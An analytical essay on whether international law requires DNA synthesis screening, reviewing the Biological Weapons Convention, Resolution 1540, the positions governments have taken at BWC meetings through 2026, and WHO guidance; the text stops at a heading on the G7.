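# DNA synthesis screening at the Biological Weapons Convention, the WHO, the G7 and other international forums

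## What is DNA synthesis screening, and does international law require it?

DNA synthesis screening means checking orders for synthetic nucleic acids before filling them. Synthetic nucleic acids are DNA or RNA made chemically or with enzymes from a digital sequence, rather than taken from an organism, and a company or institution that makes them to order is called a provider. Biologists routinely buy synthetic nucleic acids for work on vaccines, diagnostics and crops. Governments used to keep dangerous pathogens from people who would misuse them mainly by guarding samples, but a provider can make parts of a pathogen for a customer who has never had access to a sample. Two industry groups published screening codes in 2009, and the US government issued its first guidance in 2010. No treaty mentions screening, but some scholars argue that international law already obliges governments to ensure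 it happens. They rely largely on the phrase "any necessary measures" in the Biological Weapons Convention.

### How a provider screens an order

When a university laboratory orders a gene to study, it sends the sequence to a provider. The provider first screens the sequence, using software to compare it with those of regulated or dangerous organisms and toxins. The Common Mechanism is a free program that does this. According to *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), it identifies sequences of concern, finds the closest matches among regulated pathogens, and picks out benign genes that the provider can clear. Clearing benign genes is as important as flagging dangerous ones because dangerous microbes share many ordinary genes with harmless ones.

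The provider also carries out customer screening, checking who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the order. In the United States, the health department's preparedness office (ASPR) sets baseline standards for both kinds of screening in its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023). In a companion guide, ASPR recommends that everyone in the supply chain, including resellers, verify each recipient of a sequence of concern and keep records of the transfer.

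If either check flags an order, a person reviews it; otherwise, the order ships. Under a 2024 standard from the International Organization for Standardization, the provider should then get a written account of the flagged order's intended use, confirm that the customer has suitable biosafety and biosecurity controls, and look into the customer's affiliation or research history. Most flagged orders have a good explanation and go ahead.

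Providers have to refuse a few orders. Alexanian, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids*, give the main grounds for refusal: the customer wants large fragments of the smallpox genome, which are under international restriction; the customer is subject to UN Security Council sanctions; or the shipment would break export law. In other cases there is often no legal rule, and the provider decides what to sell and to whom.

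A benchtop synthesiser lets a laboratory make its own DNA, so there is no provider to do the screening. ASPR recommends that manufacturers verify who is buying the machine and have the sequence checked before synthesis begins.

### Why one country's rules leave a gap

A national law binds only the providers within its jurisdiction. Providers ship across borders, so a customer refused by one can try another in a country with looser rules or none.

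The 2024 US framework went further than most by requiring researchers with federal funding to buy only from providers that screen. Because providers around the world sell to these researchers, it gave foreign companies a reason to screen too. It did not cover privately funded buyers. A 2025 executive order called for a new framework and for measures to promote screening where no federal money is involved. In Britain, the science ministry's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024) sets "baseline expectations". As of January 2026, a proposed New Zealand bill would have made screening compulsory, and the proposed European Biotech Act also contained provisions on it. Each such rule narrows the gap, but a provider in a country without one can still take orders and save the cost of screening them. This is the practical case for an international rule, and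 the obvious place to look for one is the Biological Weapons Convention.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. It has 189 States Parties, the countries bound by the treaty, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). They may not develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The ban therefore depends on purpose rather than a fixed list of agents. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion.

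The treaty has no body to verify compliance. As Barry de Vries explains in the Lieber Institute's *Biological Weapons* (2026), a state that suspects a breach can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, and talks on a verification protocol broke down in 2001 when the United States blocked it. States Parties decide by consensus, so one government can hold up a text that all the others support. SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*, by Filippa Lentzos, describes a 2025 annual meeting largely taken up by procedural deadlock. At Review Conferences, held about every five years, the parties record what they agree on as a shared understanding of the treaty. These understandings are important to the argument for screening.

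### The argument for a duty

The fullest version of that argument is the chapter by Tessa Alexanian, Ayelet Berman, Isaac Heron and Piers Millett already cited. Alexanian and Millett work for the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), the Geneva body that develops the Common Mechanism, so two of the four have a professional interest in seeing screening spread. One can set out their reasoning as follows:

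1. Article I of the BWC covers biological agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", and so covers those made from synthetic nucleic acids.
2. Article III forbids states to transfer such agents to anyone for use as weapons.
3. Article IV obliges states to take "any necessary measures" to prohibit and prevent their development and acquisition.
4. Resolution 1540 of the UN Security Council obliges all states to keep biological weapons from non-state actors.
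5. Article X forbids states to carry out the treaty in a way that hampers peaceful biology.
6. Screening meets the duty to prevent without hampering peaceful use.
7. Therefore states should require screening, for exports and for domestic sales.

The claim about Article I is the best supported. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires a treaty's words to be given their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The BWC's stated purpose is to "exclude completely" the use of biological agents as weapons, and an exemption for agents built from ordered DNA would defeat it. In 2011 the Seventh Review Conference declared that Article I applies to all scientific and technological developments in the life sciences. The paper adds that the meaning of general treaty terms may evolve with technology, and that the International Court of Justice reasoned similarly in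 1996 when it held that the law of armed conflict applies to every kind of weapon.

Applying the ban to DNA takes a small extra step, because a length of DNA is neither a microbe nor a toxin. The best support for this step is a 2022 compilation of past Review Conference understandings, which extends the ban to agents "naturally or artificially created or altered, as well as their components". A viral gene is a component of a virus in any ordinary sense of the word. It is less clear how short a fragment can be and still count.

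Article III is about what states themselves transfer or help others to acquire, although three Review Conferences named effective export controls among the ways to carry it out. Article IV matters more for private providers because it makes each state answerable for what happens on its territory and under its jurisdiction. Since the Fourth Review Conference, the parties have agreed that national measures should exclude terrorist and criminal use. Later conferences specified that these measures include "legislative, administrative, judicial and other measures".

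The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) extends the duty to all states, including those that have not joined the BWC. States must adopt "appropriate effective" laws against non-state actors who try to make or acquire biological weapons, and must establish domestic controls over "related materials", including border and export controls. Chatham House, the London policy institute, notes that this second duty is not limited to private entities. Under the resolution's definition, DNA counts as a related material only if it could be used to make such weapons and is covered by relevant treaties and arrangements or by national control lists.

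Article X, by contrast, commits States Parties to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of biological materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Many developing countries regard this exchange as what they are due in return for their own commitments under the treaty. In 2015, for instance, Iran insisted that new science must never become a pretext for limiting trade. *BWC Article X* (2025), a study by Johns Hopkins researchers, finds that the article's scope and the standard for compliance are both still left to each state's interpretation.

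The paper argues that screening reconciles the two articles. The treaty bans hostile use, but customers who plan it will not say so, and a regulator therefore has to infer intent from what a customer orders and who the customer is. Without screening, the paper argues, a state can either let every order through unexamined, which neglects the duty to prevent, or treat every order as suspect, which hampers peaceful science. Screening singles out a small number of orders for scrutiny and leaves the rest alone.

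This argument is persuasive as a defence of screening against the charge that it violates Article X. It is weaker as a proof that only screening would do, because states have more than the two options it considers. They can also license laboratories, require permits for particular sequences, or punish unauthorised possession, and several already do.

### What states already control

Alexanian and colleagues reviewed the control lists of states they know to host synthesis companies and found that all of them control exports of some genetic elements. These states are Australia, Canada, China, the EU countries, India, Japan, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most use identical wording, which covers any genetic element that codes for genes specific to a listed virus, for a listed toxin or its sub-units, or for genes of a listed bacterium or fungus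 that are a significant hazard or could increase its ability to cause disease.

The wording is the same because of the Australia Group, an informal arrangement whose members keep common lists of items that need an export licence. AFCEA, a US association for military communications, counts 43 members, mostly Western countries and their allies. Russia and China are not members. The group is not based on a treaty, and its lists take effect only when governments write them into national law. Non-members can copy them, as Singapore does. China and South Africa use different but similar wording, which refers to sequences "associated with the pathogenicity" of listed microorganisms. If the group is one of the "arrangements" in Resolution 1540's definition of related materials, which seems the natural reading, then the definition covers the genetic elements on its lists, and every state has a duty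 to place appropriate controls on them.

Domestic laws cover synthetic nucleic acids much less consistently. The lists in Australia, China, India, Japan and South Korea name whole pathogens and do not explicitly include synthetic nucleic acids. The legal definitions in Canada, Singapore, Germany, Switzerland and several other European countries look broad enough to include synthetic nucleic acids, but the lists leave them out. The review found six countries whose domestic lists cover some synthetic DNA.

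| Country | Genetic material on the domestic list | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| France | Sequences above 800 base pairs from listed viruses, or encoding most of a viral protein; sequences above 800 base pairs from certain dangerous bacterial genes | Permission to produce or transport |
| United Kingdom | Nucleic acids that can encode infectious forms of listed microbes, make another organism more harmful, or code for listed toxins | Notice to the government before keeping or using |
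| United States | Nucleic acids that can produce infectious forms of listed viruses, or encode toxic forms of listed toxins | Registration with the federal select agent programme |
| Denmark | Sequences associated with the pathogenicity of listed organisms | Permit to possess, make, sell or transfer |
| Hungary | Same as the EU export list | Notice to a government office |
| South Africa | Same as the national export list | Declaration before transport |

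A Japanese provider, for example, may need an export licence to send a viral gene to Seoul, while the country's main infectious disease law does not cover the same gene when the buyer is in Osaka. The paper calls this disparity unjustified, and it is hard to think of a security reason for it. The more likely explanation is that many domestic lists began as rules to protect laboratory workers, who are at much less risk from fragments of the pathogens' DNA than from live pathogens.

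### Does a duty to control mean a duty to screen?

One objection to this argument rests on a literal reading of Article I, which bans agents with "no justification" for peaceful purposes. On that reading, any peaceful justification, however minor, takes the material outside the ban. Lena Raxter's *A Dangerous Loophole* (2021) identified this as a wide gap in the treaty. Almost any viral gene has some use in vaccine or diagnostic research, so almost no DNA order would fall under Article IV's duty to prevent, and Article X's duty to promote exchange would govern instead.

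Alexanian and colleagues, like Raxter, answer by pointing to state practice. Governments weigh the benefits of risky research against the possible harm from accidents or misuse, and they use control lists to restrict materials that clearly have peaceful uses. Under the Vienna Convention, such practice can inform the meaning of a treaty. The wording of Article I also supports their argument, because it ties justification to "types" and "quantities". The same viral gene can be well justified for a vaccine laboratory but not for a customer who cannot explain what it is for.

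The reply succeeds against the narrow reading, but it does not show that governments must restrict viral genes. The paper concludes that Article I "allows" states to use a stand-in for intent, which makes such restrictions permissible but not mandatory. State practice also has to be very general before it shows that the parties agree on what a treaty means. A 2022 review of Resolution 1540 found that 40% of UN members have export control lists for biological materials, and some of those lists may not cover DNA. Practice on that scale can help with interpretation, but it does not amount to agreement among 189 states.

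Other readings of Article IV differ over how much it requires. The strictest is in *Necessary Measures* (2021), a *Stanford Technology Law Review* article, which argues that the United States was in breach because it guarded access to gene fragments and synthesis tools so poorly. The article adds that the government was also violating federal law, since the treaty is part of US law. According to the University of Bradford's *National Implementation* briefing, the European Union has suggested that Article IV is an obligation of result and not only of conduct. Lawyers usually take an obligation of result to leave the means to the state, so the EU's suggestion does not necessarily support mandatory screening.

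UN advice tends to leave the choice of measures to each state. According to UNODA's *National Implementation of the Biological Weapons Convention*, the necessary measures "depend on the circumstances and legal systems" of each party, and UNODA's *Guide to Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention* lists measures that states "may consider". The phrase "appropriate effective" in Resolution 1540 gives states similar discretion. Germany used that discretion in 2011, when it described the industry's screening codes to the Review Conference and concluded that its existing law on genetic engineering was enough to deter would-be weapon makers.

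The control lists are a more promising route to screening. A provider cannot tell whether a shipment needs an export licence without comparing the sequence with the list and finding out where the customer is. Wherever the law controls DNA, then, providers have to do some screening in practice, even if the government never calls it that. But this screening covers only listed sequences, mostly when they cross a border, and a provider can learn little about a customer's purpose from their address.

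A government that exercises no control over synthetic DNA would have trouble defending its compliance with Article IV or Resolution 1540. But a government that relies on permits, notification or criminal law can reasonably argue that it has met its obligations without requiring providers to screen. The BWC has no inspectorate to judge compliance, so the question is left to the States Parties. Alexanian and colleagues acknowledge that none of the additional agreements reached so far specifically addresses screening.

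## What have governments said and agreed about screening at BWC meetings?

Governments have discussed DNA synthesis at BWC meetings since at least 2009, but they have never jointly called for screening. A few have mentioned screening, usually in a sentence or two of a long paper on new science. The line on gene synthesis that the parties adopted by consensus in 2012 does not mention it.

The weight of a BWC document depends on who has endorsed it. Background papers from the Implementation Support Unit, the treaty's small secretariat, do not commit any government. A working paper gives the view of the government or group that submits it. Only a report adopted by consensus represents the view of all the parties.

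### The first papers, 2009 to 2012

Screening came up in December 2009, soon after two industry groups had published their codes. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Background information on scientific and technological developments* (2009) is dated 2 December and went to that month's Meeting of States Parties, although Alexanian and colleagues assign it to the Meeting of Experts. In a passage they quote, the unit noted "an almost industry wide acceptance that screening of orders will be necessary". It added that the two groups disagreed over whether screening could be fully automated or needed expert review. The unit, a secretariat, was describing what companies thought, not what governments wanted.

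Governments wrote about screening for the Seventh Review Conference in 2011. Before the conference, several governments submitted reviews of recent science, which the secretariat issued together as an addendum to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *New scientific and technological developments relevant to the Convention* (2011). Alexanian and colleagues date the conference to 2014, but the parties adopted the *Final Document of the Seventh Review Conference* (2011) on 22 December 2011.

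Germany gave the fullest account of screening. It described both industry codes and estimated that the companies following them handled over 80% of orders, though they made up less than half of the world's 25 or so gene synthesis firms. US and German officials had discussed whether governments needed to go further than this self-regulation, and the United States then issued voluntary guidance. Germany "did not see any need for additional government action", because German law already required authorisation for genetic engineering and did not allow amateurs to do it in a garage.

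The United Kingdom came closer to endorsing screening. It listed several options for governing synthetic biology, including regulation, education, and self-regulation through "codes of conduct and screening frameworks", and called such measures relevant to Article IV, the duty to prevent. Alexanian and colleagues accurately cite this as a British statement that screening is relevant to Article IV, but screening was one example among several, and Britain did not say which options states should choose.

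Other submissions, from China and South Africa, discussed synthesis in general but did not propose that providers screen orders. China warned that terrorists could exploit published DNA sequences and urged states to standardise their import and export rules for dual-use biological products (those with both peaceful and hostile uses). South Africa thought the hostile use of synthetic genomes could be one of the most important concerns.

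The Review Conference also put DNA synthesis on the programme for 2012. According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Advances in enabling technologies* (2012), the parties were to consider "high-throughput systems for sequencing, synthesizing and analyzing DNA" along with computational tools and systems biology. Alexanian and colleagues write that the BWC has included screening in its official work schedule, but this agenda item mentions DNA synthesis without mentioning screening. The BioWeapons Prevention Project (BWPP) recorded that Marcus Graf of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group, spoke on biosecurity in synthetic biology as a guest of the July 2012 Meeting of Experts.

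In December, the parties agreed by consensus on the *Report of the Meeting of States Parties* (2012), in which they gave examples of how to gain the benefits of new technologies while reducing the risks. One was to support the beneficial uses of gene synthesis "while ensuring their use is fully consistent with the peaceful object and purpose" of the treaty. Alexanian and colleagues take this as a common understanding that states must balance access to synthesis with control over it. That is a fair reading, since ensuring peaceful use requires some kind of control. But the parties did not say what the control should be, or whether companies or governments should exercise it.

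The parties were at least as interested in access to these technologies. They shared the view that states should facilitate the fullest possible exchange of them wherever their use is fully consistent with the treaty, according to UN Geneva's (2012) summary of the meeting. The text also has less standing than a Review Conference declaration. The annual meetings from 2012 to 2015 were held to discuss these subjects and promote common understanding of them (BWC Meeting of Experts, *Report the Meeting of Experts*, 2012).

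### Iran's warning and the papers of 2018

Iran submitted its paper against "trade limitations (sanctions)", mentioned earlier, to the 2015 Meeting of Experts. It also argued that advances in DNA sequencing and synthesis should make vaccines, medicines and diagnostics simpler and cheaper to produce in developing countries. Iran was writing about synthesis and trade in general, and the passages Alexanian and colleagues quote do not mention screening. Even so, a government that holds this view would scrutinise any rule that lets foreign companies refuse its scientists' orders.

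The subject came up again in 2018, when several governments submitted papers to a Meeting of Experts on science and technology. In a paper on genome editing, Australia suggested that states might manage the risks of synthetic biology through "careful regulation of materials, including the distribution of synthetic DNA". Screening would be one way to do this, but Australia did not mention it in that passage. The United Kingdom reviewed progress in making peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, and considered parallels with nucleic acid screening, but did not propose screening to other states.

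The United States made the strongest case for international action. It warned that biosecurity controls may be insufficient if they rely mainly on guarding access to existing pathogens. It argued that because companies in many countries make synthetic genes, and researchers in many States Parties benefit from them, greater safety and security "will require discussions at international fora". The United States did not say in that passage what talks about gene synthesis should produce, or that the BWC should host them.

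Venezuela submitted another paper on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. Alexanian and colleagues place it at the 2012 meeting, but their reference list gives it a 2018 document number. The movement, which by their count represented 127 States Parties, saw "a need to regulate" synthetic biology and its underlying technologies, partly to prevent uses contrary to the treaty. It insisted that regulation must not hamper legitimate science, especially science that benefits developing countries. Because the paper dates from 2018, it shows that a group to which Iran belongs still accepted regulation in principle three years after Iran's warning.

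### Why transfers divide the parties

The parties have argued about transfers for decades. Exporting states want to decide for themselves whether a shipment might contribute to a biological weapon, since Article III forbids them to help anyone acquire one. Many importing states fear that exporters will deny them technology on vague or political grounds. They cite Article X, and some want a way to challenge the refusal of an export licence.

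Screening is part of this dispute, although diplomats seldom say so. When a provider turns down a foreign customer, it makes much the same judgement as an export licensing office, and the effect on the customer is similar. A country with few providers of its own could see a duty to screen as one more export control, applied by a private company.

Defenders of screening usually argue that it lets nearly all orders through. That addresses concerns about how many scientists a rule would affect, but not about who decides which orders to refuse or what a laboratory can do if a provider wrongly refuses its order. A government with these remaining concerns could reasonably ask for published criteria and a means of appeal before agreeing to anything.

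### The Working Group's draft report

The Ninth Review Conference set up the Working Group in 2022 to recommend ways to strengthen the treaty, including possible legally binding measures. The group's seven topics include scientific developments, national implementation, and cooperation under Article X. Screening could fit under any of these.

The Chair of the BWC Working Group issued the *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) in October 2025. Its recommendations on science and technology encourage States Parties to promote voluntary codes of conduct, monitor emerging technologies, share their national approaches and explore practical measures for governing biological security, including "wider adherence to relevant recognised guidelines". Under another paragraph, states would take national circumstances into account when developing domestic "necessary measures" against the misuse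 of new technologies. None of these recommendations mentions synthesis screening. Governments could still present a screening requirement as one of the necessary measures, or cite national circumstances as a reason not to have one.

The draft does name the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists, which States Parties would "welcome" as one useful model for voluntary use. As their title indicates, the guidelines address how scientists should behave, whereas screening is a check that a provider makes before shipping an order.

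The Working Group also has to make recommendations for two new bodies, one to promote cooperation under Article X and the other to review scientific developments and advise the parties. The scientific body may matter more for screening than any wording in the draft, because it would give the parties a standing source of technical advice, which they have lacked when reviewing new science at past meetings.

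### The August 2026 session

The Working Group met for the ninth time from 17 to 21 August 2026. Richard Guthrie, who writes daily reports on BWC meetings for non-governmental organisations, covered the session in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The Chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, opened the session by pointing to recent reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. He warned of a gap between such capabilities and the parties' collective ability to govern them and prevent misuse. Meyer did not mention DNA orders in the reported remarks, but the remarks are relevant to screening because someone has to make the DNA before a virus designed on a computer can cause harm.

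On the second day the Chair announced that delegations had formally agreed 90.6% of the text. By the end of the week the figure was 93.5%, but that included passages they had agreed only informally. All of this agreement is provisional, so if the parties do not adopt the whole report, no government has to stand by the parts it accepted.

The dispute over the Tianjin Guidelines, which are voluntary, shows how hard the remaining few per cent could be. The United States proposed deleting the sentence that refers to them. The wording had already changed from "welcome" to the weaker "acknowledge", and Iran suggested weakening it again, to "take note". China replied that an earlier version had said "endorse" and that it could not accept anything weaker than "acknowledge".

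Transfer controls were even harder to agree on. The Chair asked Australia, Cuba and the Netherlands to look for wording that both exporters and importers could accept. He or she also took the related question of economic sanctions out of the main debate so that other work could continue. India and Norway led private talks on sanctions, and one of the facilitators saw only "a very slim and a very narrow landing zone". On the last day, the parties agreed a paragraph on "restrictions and/or limitations" on transfers, which the drafters had rewritten to recall what earlier Review Conferences had said. The parties accepted one of its two sub-paragraphs and left the other open.

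Delegations made more progress on the planned scientific body. They agreed that its Review Group would report to the parties every year and could have working groups for a set period. They also settled the paragraph on the topics it would discuss.

As of 5 December 2026, the Working Group had one session left, from 7 to 11 December. The annual Meeting of States Parties, from 14 to 16 December, will set the dates of the Tenth Review Conference, due in 2027. Ambassador Leonardo Bencini of Italy, who presided over the 2022 conference that created the Working Group, was optimistic about an agreement in December but warned that without one "the whole process risks imploding". CBW Events reports that some individual delegates were already wondering whether to pursue biological weapons control in another forum. One candidate is the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons and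 has no equivalent of the disputed Article X.

### Proposals for the Tenth Review Conference

Alexanian and colleagues want the Tenth Review Conference to address screening directly, and they have drafted a statement for it. The conference would call on States Parties to adopt "legislative, administrative, judicial and other measures, including penal legislation" to ensure that anyone who makes, transfers or stockpiles synthetic nucleic acids that could be misused also screens the orders. States would also have to avoid restricting transfers for peaceful purposes. Alexanian and colleagues suggest placing the text under both Article IV and Article X, perhaps in identical words.

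The drafting is skilful because the list of measures repeats what three Review Conferences have said about Article IV, so only the duty to screen is new. The parties have also used past Review Conferences to agree on specific ways of carrying out the treaty, for example on laboratory biosecurity and disease surveillance. But the safeguard for peaceful trade uses the phrase "restrictions and/or limitations", which the Working Group struggled with in August 2026. The paragraph that the parties then provisionally agreed may make the phrase easier to use again, though it could also reopen the argument about what counts as a restriction.

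They also propose including screening in the work programme that follows the conference. They leave the form open because nobody yet knows how the parties will organise that work. Screening could be a separate topic in a given year, have its own working group, be covered throughout the discussions of science, national implementation and cooperation, or be assigned to a new standing body. In each case, they want companies, scientists and non-governmental organisations to take part alongside governments.

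They also want states to bring their domestic rules into line with their export rules, which cover synthetic DNA far more often. At a minimum, the agreed statement would apply to sales at home as well as abroad. A more ambitious version would have states copy the wording on genetic elements from their export lists into their domestic lists. Ideally, they would like states to begin defining what they control by harmful biological function as well as by organism name. Under their proposal, each state would set its own rules, without a model law from the BWC, and use BWC meetings to compare experience.

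Matching the two sets of rules has a diplomatic advantage that the paper does not stress. Iran's complaint in 2015 was about limits on trade. A rule that applies only to exports subjects foreign customers to more suspicion than domestic ones. Importing states might more easily accept a rule that covers every order, because it treats all customers alike, at least formally.

### Does a consensus already exist?

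Alexanian and colleagues argue that states with different backgrounds and priorities have recognised both that the treaty covers DNA synthesis and that screening is useful. They conclude that "a broad consensus already exists" and that the next Review Conference "only needs to capture it".

The part of this claim about the treaty's scope is well founded. The parties have repeatedly agreed that the ban covers artificially made agents, and the 2012 text shows that they want gene synthesis to be used only for peaceful purposes. The Non-Aligned Movement, whose members make up a majority of the parties, also supports regulation in its paper. None of the statements described here opposes screening as such.

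There is much less evidence of agreement on screening itself. In the BWC papers quoted or described here, only Germany and the United Kingdom clearly refer to it. Germany saw no need for further government action, and the United Kingdom listed screening as an option in 2011 and used it as a comparison in 2018. Australia and the United States wanted more control or more discussion, which is compatible with screening but is not a request for it. A few papers over a decade are also weak evidence of what the governments that submitted nothing think. BWC meetings work by consensus, so a government that has kept quiet can still object when it sees a text.

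The authors expect less agreement on what screening should look like in practice. A state might accept that screening is useful in general but still reject a particular list of sequences, or object to foreign companies judging its scientists. The proposed statement leaves these details to each state, which makes it easier to adopt but also means that two countries could both comply while screening very differently.

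Getting screening into the work programme in 2027 therefore looks easier than getting an agreed statement on it. Governments can agree to discuss a subject while they still disagree about it, and in 2018 the United States asked only for discussion. If the parties cannot settle whether to "acknowledge" a voluntary code for scientists, they are unlikely to call for screening laws without a long argument.

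## What have the WHO, the G7 and other international bodies done about screening?

The World Health Organization's (WHO) advice on screening is more direct than anything the BWC parties have agreed. Its *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) suggests that governments use laws, regulations or voluntary guidance to have providers check both the sequence and the customer. But this advice is not binding, and it appears in an annex, in the discussion of a fictional case. Outside experts have also spoken to some governments about screening at a conference of a G7-led partnership, but this does not commit those governments to act.

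### What the WHO framework is

The framework is a guide to managing the risks of biological research, whether from accidents or deliberate misuse. It is mainly for policymakers and regulators, but also for scientists, universities, funders, publishers and companies. The WHO calls it the first global framework of its kind and says it is not meant to be prescriptive or to set specific standards. It does not bind governments, which are supposed to adapt it to their own needs and resources.

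The WHO drew up the framework with five groups of experts and then put a draft out for three weeks of public comment. Governments could respond, but unlike at BWC meetings, they did not have to agree on every phrase. This probably made it easier to be specific about screening, but it also means nobody can cite the framework as proof of what the WHO's 194 member states want.

The framework's named contributors include scientists, officials, funders and journal editors, but none is listed as working for a DNA synthesis company. That may be one reason so little of the main text deals with what a provider does.

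### Advice for companies and governments

Apart from general remarks on synthetic biology, the main text discusses synthesis companies in two places. The first is a short passage on the private sector, where the WHO describes the IGSC's voluntary screening as an example of self-governance but does not ask other companies to join. The WHO also says that oversight should cover privately funded research, which many countries leave out, as well as public research. Its example is Canada, where the law requires anyone doing biological research to assess whether others could misuse it, regardless of who funds it. The 2024 US framework on screening also left out privately funded research.

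The second is a checklist for the private sector, which the WHO says is meant for gene synthesis companies, among others. A company should ask what an order is for, what harm it could do and whether the benefits outweigh the risks. It should also ask whether export controls apply, whether the customer meets national legal requirements, whether the company has ways to verify "the bona fides of the order or customer", and whether it must notify a government agency of any risk.

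Together these questions cover much of customer screening. The checklist only implies sequence screening, since a company cannot judge the risk of an order without knowing the sequence. It does not specify when a company should refuse an order, and the WHO describes all its checklists as illustrative.

The checklist for national governments covers rules on laboratory safety and security, inventories of dangerous pathogens, export controls, and oversight of research that others could misuse, but not whether providers screen their orders. A health ministry could therefore complete the whole list without considering who can buy synthetic DNA. This omission is the more surprising one because governments are the framework's main audience.

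### The scenario of an unchecked order

The advice on screening is in an annex of seven fictional scenarios. In the one on DNA synthesis, a graduate student is studying how the immune system responds to pox viruses, work that might eventually help with a vaccine. The usual laboratory methods fail, so the student's supervisor agrees to order the DNA from a provider. They choose one outside the IGSC because it is the cheapest. They have already worked out safety procedures with the university's biosafety officer, and the experiments go as planned.

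Five years later, another student finds the order in the laboratory's records. Without asking the supervisor, the student orders more DNA, uses material left in the freezer, and eventually produces a virus that readily infects a new kind of animal. The story ends with the student considering self-infection to find out whether the virus can infect people too.

The WHO finds failures at almost every level. The company should have screened the orders, made sure the supervisor had approved each one, and kept records of the laboratory's earlier purchases. The supervisor had not taught the students enough about the risks and did not track who was using the more dangerous viruses. The university apparently did not require a review of the new experiments. Colleagues were well placed to notice that something was wrong, but they needed training and the university's support to report it.

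The provider's absence from the IGSC matters less than it first appears. The order that went to the non-member was for approved, legitimate research, and a careful provider would probably have filled it. The WHO does not say who filled the later orders. An IGSC member would have found that the customer was a real student in a laboratory that worked on these viruses, and it might have filled those orders too unless it contacted the supervisor or the university.

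The customer in this case is a genuine researcher acting without permission, whereas the worry in BWC discussions is usually about terrorists and states. Confirming the customer's affiliation is therefore not enough. The WHO thinks the company might have prevented the outcome by checking with the university first.

The WHO then lists actions for each party to consider.

| Party | What the WHO suggests |
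|---|---|
| Provider | Follow established protocols for screening sequences and customers. Fill orders containing regulated pathogens only if the customer's institution shows a legitimate interest and the necessary permits. Possibly require a signature from the head of the laboratory or the institution. |
| University | Decide who may order genetic material and who may use dangerous stocks, and keep records of access. Employ trained biosafety officers who inspect laboratories. |
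| Head of the laboratory | Know which experiments are under way, and encourage students to raise safety questions. |
| Government | Adopt laws, regulations or voluntary guidance requiring adequate screening of sequences and customers. |

The advice to providers is the most demanding. Under the ISO standard described earlier, a provider asks for a written account of what a flagged order is for. The WHO wants the customer's institution to vouch for the order, which would probably have exposed the second student. That requirement would also slow legitimate orders, and it is hard to apply to a small company whose founder is its only scientist.

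The condition about permits depends on national law. Alexanian and colleagues found only six countries whose domestic lists cover some synthetic DNA. Elsewhere, a laboratory that wants only a fragment of a pathogen's DNA may have no permit to show because it does not need one.

The WHO's advice to governments is much looser. Voluntary guidance like Britain's would satisfy it as well as a criminal law would, and the WHO does not define "adequate" screening. It says national laws and policies could fill the gap left by companies outside the IGSC, which it puts at 20% of providers worldwide, citing the consortium's website. That figure should be treated with caution because it may be a share of the market rather than of companies. Germany estimated in 2011 that the companies following the industry codes handled most orders but were a minority of firms. If the 20% is a market share, the number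 of companies outside the consortium could be much larger than the WHO implies.

### Where the framework's attention lies

The WHO ends the scenario with Germany as an example of good governance. German law requires institutions that do genetic engineering to have trained biosafety officers, and makes laboratory heads personally liable for following the rules. Genetic engineering with pathogens needs approval from local authorities, who also inspect laboratories and their stocks. Such rules might well have stopped the second student. But they apply only to laboratories, not to providers, so they do little about a customer who has no laboratory to inspect. Germany had relied on the same kind of rules at the BWC in 2011.

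Another annex has a similar emphasis in its account of a historical case. In 2002, US researchers reported that they had made poliovirus, partly with DNA ordered from a company. The WHO describes how journals later began to review papers for security risks and how the US government set up an advisory board and new policies on risky research. It notes that the number of synthesis companies has grown rapidly, and that the later US policies still did not cover this experiment because poliovirus was not on their lists. But it does not mention screening among the changes since 2002, even though the industry codes and US guidance were more than ten years old when the annex was written.

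In the main text, the WHO warns that lists of dangerous research and materials can quickly become outdated, and suggests more flexible rules based on risk. Yet in the scenario, its advice to providers depends on whether an order contains a "regulated" pathogen. That gives a company a clear rule, but no guidance on a harmful sequence that no government has listed. Alexanian and colleagues' proposal to define controlled DNA partly by its biological function is one response to this problem.

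### What the WHO has done since 2022

The WHO's later material is less specific about providers. *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (5 February 2026) is a supplement for groups that the framework covers less fully. "Dual-use research" is research done for good purposes that someone could also use to cause harm. The answer on the private sector encourages companies to have robust safety and security measures, fund ethical research, follow industry best practice and work closely with regulators. The document does not mention DNA synthesis or screening. The 2022 checklist would give a provider more practical help, since it at least includes a question about how the provider verifies its customers.

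The WHO also offers an online course, and in February it said that a Biorisk Implementation and Evaluation Tool for governments was forthcoming. The 2022 government checklist has no question about DNA orders, but the new tool could include one.

The WHO has also arranged a pilot of the framework in Uganda. The WHO's *Piloting of the global guidance framework* introduces the pilot with general remarks on the benefits and dangers of combining biology with artificial intelligence, and does not mention screening. A pilot could still be useful for screening, even in a country that imports most of its synthetic DNA, because universities anywhere can decide who may place orders.

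The review of the framework itself may be a better opportunity. In 2022, the WHO said it would look at new evidence and users' experience three to five years after publication, or between 2025 and 2027. It could then add a question about providers to the government checklist, or move the advice on screening from the annex to the main text. If the WHO revises the framework the way it wrote it, neither change would need the consensus that the BWC requires. Supporters of screening could then cite clearer WHO advice at the Tenth Review Conference, if the revision came out in time.

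### The G7's Global Partnership

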